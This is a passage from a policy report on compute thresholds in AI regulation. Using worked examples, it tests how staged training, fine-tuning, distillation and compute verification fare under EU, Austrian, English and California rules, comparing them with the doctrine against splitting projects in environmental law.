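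That is enough to matter near a threshold. If one method gives 9 × 10^24 and the other 1.26 × 10^25, a developer free to choose will be tempted to report the lower figure. The experts wanted developers to report both and use the geometric mean, here about 1.06 × 10^25, which is just over the threshold. The Commission instead accepts a single estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training, but it means a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could be above the threshold.

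### Checking the developer's figure

A regulator has to catch developers who report too little compute and those who don't report a training run at all. To check a reported figure, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing estimates made in different ways, including one based on the electricity the developer used. A model that performs far better than expected from its reported compute also deserves a closer look. But a developer could carefully falsify its numbers so that they agree, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

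Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence. They already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Detailed records of network traffic and chip activity could help distinguish training from other work. Such records help less when the developer owns its data centres or belongs to the same corporate group as the cloud company.

Finding unreported runs is harder, because the regulator first has to know who has enough chips. The study suggests keeping a map of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110 included a limited version of this last idea, for foreign customers of American cloud companies.

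About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to use most of these methods. Even then, a determined developer could divide its training among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part.

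## Staged AI training tested against the environmental rules

A developer can divide a model's training into stages without using several cloud companies. Suppose a model gets 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and then two further stages of 2 × 10^24 each. No stage alone reaches the European threshold of 10 × 10^24, but the total is 11 × 10^24.

In one version of the example, a single developer carries out all three stages over two years. In the other, one company pre-trains the model and publishes the weights, an unrelated company trains them further and publishes the result, and a third company does the same.

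Legislators wrote the environmental rules for projects such as roads and car parks. The results below are this report's own application of those rules to AI, and no court or regulator has endorsed them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several ways to get around compute thresholds but does not make the comparison with environmental law.

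### Counting the stages

A per-run count compares each stage with the threshold separately, so the stages of 7, 2 and 2 all stay below it, whoever does the training. A cumulative count gives running totals of 7, 9 and 11, so the model crosses the threshold at the third stage. If three developers each train one stage, the total compute used to train the weights is still 11, but no company's total exceeds 7.

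The European Commission's one-third rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model, but it can be tested on both versions. A third of the original 7 is about 2.3, so neither later stage exceeds the limit alone. Together they total 4, or 57% of the original, which is over the limit. The single developer would therefore exceed it only if the two later stages counted as one modification. The two outside companies would not exceed it, because the rule doesn't add different companies' stages together.

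Austria's formula ignores ownership, which ought to help with the three companies. The third stage brings the total to 11 units, but its own 2 units are 20% of the 10-unit threshold, below the 25% minimum share, so the authority would not examine it. A single stage of 4 units would have led to an examination.

Small changes in the numbers can change the result. If the last company used 3 units instead of 2, it would be covered by Austria's formula, because 3 is 30% of the threshold. Under the one-third rule, the result would depend on which model counts as the original. Three units is 43% of the first company's 7, which is above the limit, but exactly a third of the 9 units used to train the weights that the last company received, and the rule applies only above a third.

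Austrian judges disregarded the minimum share when a developer had no objective reason for dividing a project. That approach would rarely work for AI. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already attempt the tasks, so developers have a good technical reason to train in stages.

### Asking what each stage is for

The single developer's stages meet two of the English factors, because they have a common owner and the later ones could not exist without the pre-trained weights. Simultaneous determination has no equivalent in AI training, because nobody grants permission for a training run. The remaining factor is whether the first stage stands alone, and the courts decided the Grantham bypass and Tewkesbury bridge cases on that question.

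A pre-trained model can resemble either case. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant. Pre-training looks like the bridge in a field if the developer always meant to add that stage and never sold the raw model, and more like the bypass if the developer sold an earlier version for a year.

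An English judge would probably treat the three unrelated companies' work as three projects, because the companies share no owner or plan and the first company's model was useful to others as soon as it appeared. The Irish court similarly separated two wind farms that might share a substation. The Madrid factors are looser, and a judge applying them could group the three stages because each builds on the last and stages on the same weights are about as close together as projects can be.

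Independent utility is the easiest test for a developer to satisfy, because almost every training stage produces a model that somebody would pay for. The American gas company that upgraded its pipeline in four parts argued similarly that it could sell the capacity of each upgrade. That argument failed partly because the upgrades overlapped in time, so a developer that plans its second stage during the first would be in a weaker position than one that waits a year.

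| Rule | Would it count one developer's stages together? | And those of three unrelated companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-run count | No | No |
| Cumulative count that follows the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative count that follows the company | Yes | No |
| One-third rule | Only if the two later stages are one modification | No |
| Austria's formula, with its 25% minimum share | No | No |
| English single-project factors | Probably, if the developer planned all the stages | Probably not |
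| Independent utility | Only if the earlier versions had little use of their own | No |

Only a total of training compute that follows the weights from stage to stage works in both versions. The tests of purpose work less well here than they did for bridges and logging roads, because a model may be a good product after two of its three stages, whereas half a bridge is useless.

### Where the comparison holds and where it doesn't

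The physical link between training stages is stronger than most geographic links between projects. Each stage starts from the exact weights that the previous one produced, so an official with the training records would not have to argue about proximity. Common control applies to AI companies in much the same way as it did to the eight landowning companies at the Austrian shopping centre. A developer that reserves chips for reinforcement learning before it finishes pre-training also leaves evidence of a common plan, similar to Tewkesbury's funding agreement.

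Training operations can be added exactly, in any order and across every kind of training, which makes cumulative totals much easier to calculate for AI than for environmental effects. A river might clear the silt from one quarry but not from four, so the combined effect can't be found by adding up the separate ones. However, the total number of operations is an exact measure only of compute. Two units of compute spent on reinforcement learning may add far more or far less capability than two more units spent on pre-training.

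Many models can also be built from the same weights, while a section of road usually belongs to one route. Pistillo and Villalobos report that at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If the first company in the example had used 11 units instead of 7, a total that carried over with the weights would put every version of its model over the threshold, including one that a student had adjusted in an afternoon. Some minimum share is therefore hard to avoid, although it was the weak point of Austria's formula.

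Timing is less of a problem than with roads, because tests on a finished model cover the results of all its training. A rule that applies only at the third stage can therefore still lead to a study of the whole model, and the developer can still decide not to release it. But the developer can't withdraw weights published after the first stage.

### A cut-off at 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning compute towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They were writing about the American executive order of 2023, since withdrawn, which left the matter open.

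They considered counting all fine-tuning, as Europe seemed to, but thought it impractical. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and companies do it constantly, often to make a model follow instructions or behave well. The 15% limit is meant to separate this routine work from what they call "disguised model retraining".

In the worked example, 15% of the original 7 units is 1.05, so each later stage counts and the total reaches 11. The words "in the aggregate" also close the gap that the Austrian developers found. If a company added four rounds of 1 unit each, each round would be about 14% of the original, but the second would take the sum of the added rounds past 15%. It is unclear whether that sum includes rounds by different companies, and the paper's example has a single developer.

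Pistillo and Villalobos read California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations. That would have left a different gap, because a developer could have started with a model just below that figure and fine-tuned it with as much compute as it liked.

They argue for 15% partly because it spares small organisations. Training a model with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million at the time, so 15% would cost about $15 million, which only a large company could afford. The argument is weaker at Europe's threshold, where 15% of the invented model's pre-training would cost about $1 million at the same price per operation, which many more companies could afford.

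One of their examples also seems to be wrong. It suggests that, under their rule, the 10^26 threshold would cover a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Counting fine-tuning would bring that model over the threshold only if the developer used more than five times as much compute for fine-tuning as for the original training. Fine-tuning that adds 15% takes a model over the threshold only if the original training used about 8.7 × 10^25 operations or more.

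### Where the 15% comes from

The figure rests on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Pistillo and Villalobos used data from the Chinchilla paper, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1% and therefore looked for a fall of 2%, to be 95% sure that extra training had improved the model. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, compute has to grow by a factor of

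0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out part of the Chinchilla formula. In the 2022 fit, loss has a floor of about 1.69, because no model can predict text perfectly, and only the part above the floor shrinks as compute grows. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.94, roughly that of Chinchilla itself. Only 0.25 of it is above the floor. A 2% fall in the whole loss is about 0.039, which is nearly 16% of that 0.25, so the calculation becomes

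0.845^(−1/0.15) ≈ 3.1

The developer would have to triple the compute, rather than add 15%, to get the same detectable improvement. The factor would be even higher for a larger model, whose loss is closer to the floor. On this calculation, the two later stages in the worked example would not count, either separately or added together.

Replacing 15% with 200% would be a mistake, though, because the formula describes pre-training, and many later stages now consist of reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pre-training loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cut-off derived from pre-training loss can't account for that difference.

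The age of the data matters for the same reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before. It dates the change to April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Data from 2022 can't show how much capability a developer now gets from an extra 15% of compute.

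Small amounts of training can matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one fine-tuning method drastically improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. A regulator has to set a limit somewhere, and 15% may be a sensible administrative limit, but the derivation doesn't show that new capabilities appear at that point.

### Models that learn from other models

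Every rule in the table depends on a connection between stages, most obviously the weights. A developer can avoid that connection through distillation, because a student model learns from its teacher's outputs and shares none of its weights. The student also needs much less compute because it starts with good examples.

How much compute this saves is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos use an estimate of up to about ten times. The results they cite range from 60% less compute for the same performance, a factor of 2.5, to a model that its developers distilled with 50 times less. Some of their other evidence is about model size rather than training compute. A student model ten times smaller than its teacher may also perform worse, which would make the saving for equal performance smaller. Ten is probably too high as a general figure, though individual developers may do better.

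They offer two remedies. The first is to regulate the student whenever the teacher's own compute exceeds the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. The second is to lower the threshold for student models in proportion to the compute saved, to 10^24 in Europe and 10^25 in the United States.

Suppose somebody uses the finished model from the worked example, with its 11 units, to train a student with 0.5 units. The first remedy covers the student because of its teacher, but the second doesn't, because 0.5 is still below the lowered threshold of 1. If the teacher is instead the model after pre-training, with 7 units, and the student uses 2, only the second remedy covers the student. The regulator would then have to supervise the student but not its teacher, which is probably more capable.

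The first remedy seems better. It resembles the Spanish railway case, in which the Court of Justice treated a short section as part of the long-distance line it belonged to. But the remedy needs a limit, since a developer might take only a few thousand answers from a large model. It also requires a regulator to know about models that a company keeps to itself. Neither remedy is in force in Europe.

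A related technique adds new, untrained parameters to an existing model and then trains the enlarged version. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, and they also suggest a lower threshold for it, of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe. If the second stage in the worked example used this technique, the model would exceed that threshold with its 9 units, rather than needing 10.

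### Does less compute mean less capability?

A developer that splits a road project to stay under a threshold still gets the whole road. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI governance, argues that compute thresholds are harder to avoid, because an AI developer that uses less compute generally ends up with a less capable model. The article, later developed with Leonie Koessler, contrasts this with scores on a benchmark, or standard test. A developer could lower such a score without making the model much less capable in general.

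The argument applies to a developer that trains less, not to one that splits the same training into pieces, as in the worked example, where the final model has had all 11 units. The argument therefore works only if training is counted cumulatively.

Heim limited the claim to a given architecture and algorithm, and noted that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. This qualification had become very important by December 2026. Kaplan's article on pacing the frontier states that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the article's statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

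So these Anthropic models were below 10^26 even with the later stages counted. They fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although some were at the frontier, and no rule on splitting would bring them in. Europe's lower threshold may still cover many of them, depending on how far below 10^26 they were.

The statement covers most but not all of the models. One commenter in the backslashN thread points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and guesses about 3 × 10^26 for one of them. Outside estimates for the industry are higher. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated leading models with roughly 10^27 and objected that a safety threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. If some leading models need less than 10^26,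 that threshold is closer to the frontier than Sacks assumed.

Heim's argument holds at any given time, because a company that cuts its compute using the methods it already has will get a worse model. But over several years, a fixed threshold exempts steadily better models. A regulator can lower the threshold, but the rule will then also cover more companies with older, less efficient methods.

A training threshold also leaves out compute spent after training, whereas Madrid had to consider the traffic on its ring road as well as the construction. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for each answer can improve a model about as much as 100 times more training compute, within limits. They would add the equivalent training compute to the training total, although they acknowledge that using more compute for each answer may be too expensive to be a good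 way to avoid regulation.

### Testing the model instead

Regulators are concerned about capability, so they could make it the trigger. In the worked example, a test of the finished model would give the same result whether one company trained it in three stages or three companies took turns, so nobody would have to decide which stages belong together. A capability trigger would also cover a student model whose own training took little compute, and a model that became more capable because of a better algorithm.

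But a regulator can only use a test it trusts. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role policymakers expect them to play. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues more specifically that we are running out of tests that could show a model is *not* able to do something dangerous. A threshold needs this kind of test because a model that scores below the threshold is exempt from the duties.

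Another objection is that a developer has to train a model before testing it, though capability triggers can sometimes apply before a model is finished. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic decided in November that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy, about AI doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to a document from the day before, Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a regulator would find it hard to enforce a legal duty that depends on a company's forecast of its own research.

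Pre-training loss is a measure between the two, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for shared limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR as saying that it is "directionally much better than just compute", because it reflects gains in efficiency. But Kaplan points out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If both later stages in the example were reinforcement learning, the recorded loss would be the same after 7 units as after 11. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's objections, notes that a limit on loss would also encourage companies to do more of their work in those stages.

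Regulators could also count compute by company instead of by model. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that covers all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. The definition is meant to hold up even if companies relabel their work, and it errs toward counting too much. Like Italy's cap on the total area one oil company could explore, a company-wide count makes it pointless for a single developer to divide a model into stages. It does not stop three unrelated companies from dividing the stages among themselves, because their totals would still be 7, 2 and 2.

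California has to choose among these approaches soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before training, all of which favour compute. But proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would make total training compute less important.

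The two kinds of trigger can also work in sequence. Heim saw compute as a reason to look more closely at a model, not as the only basis for regulating it, much like a size threshold that leads to screening. For this to work with three unrelated companies, the last one has to know before it starts that 9 units of compute have already gone into the weights it downloaded. A law could require anyone who publishes weights above a certain size to publish the running total of compute with them.
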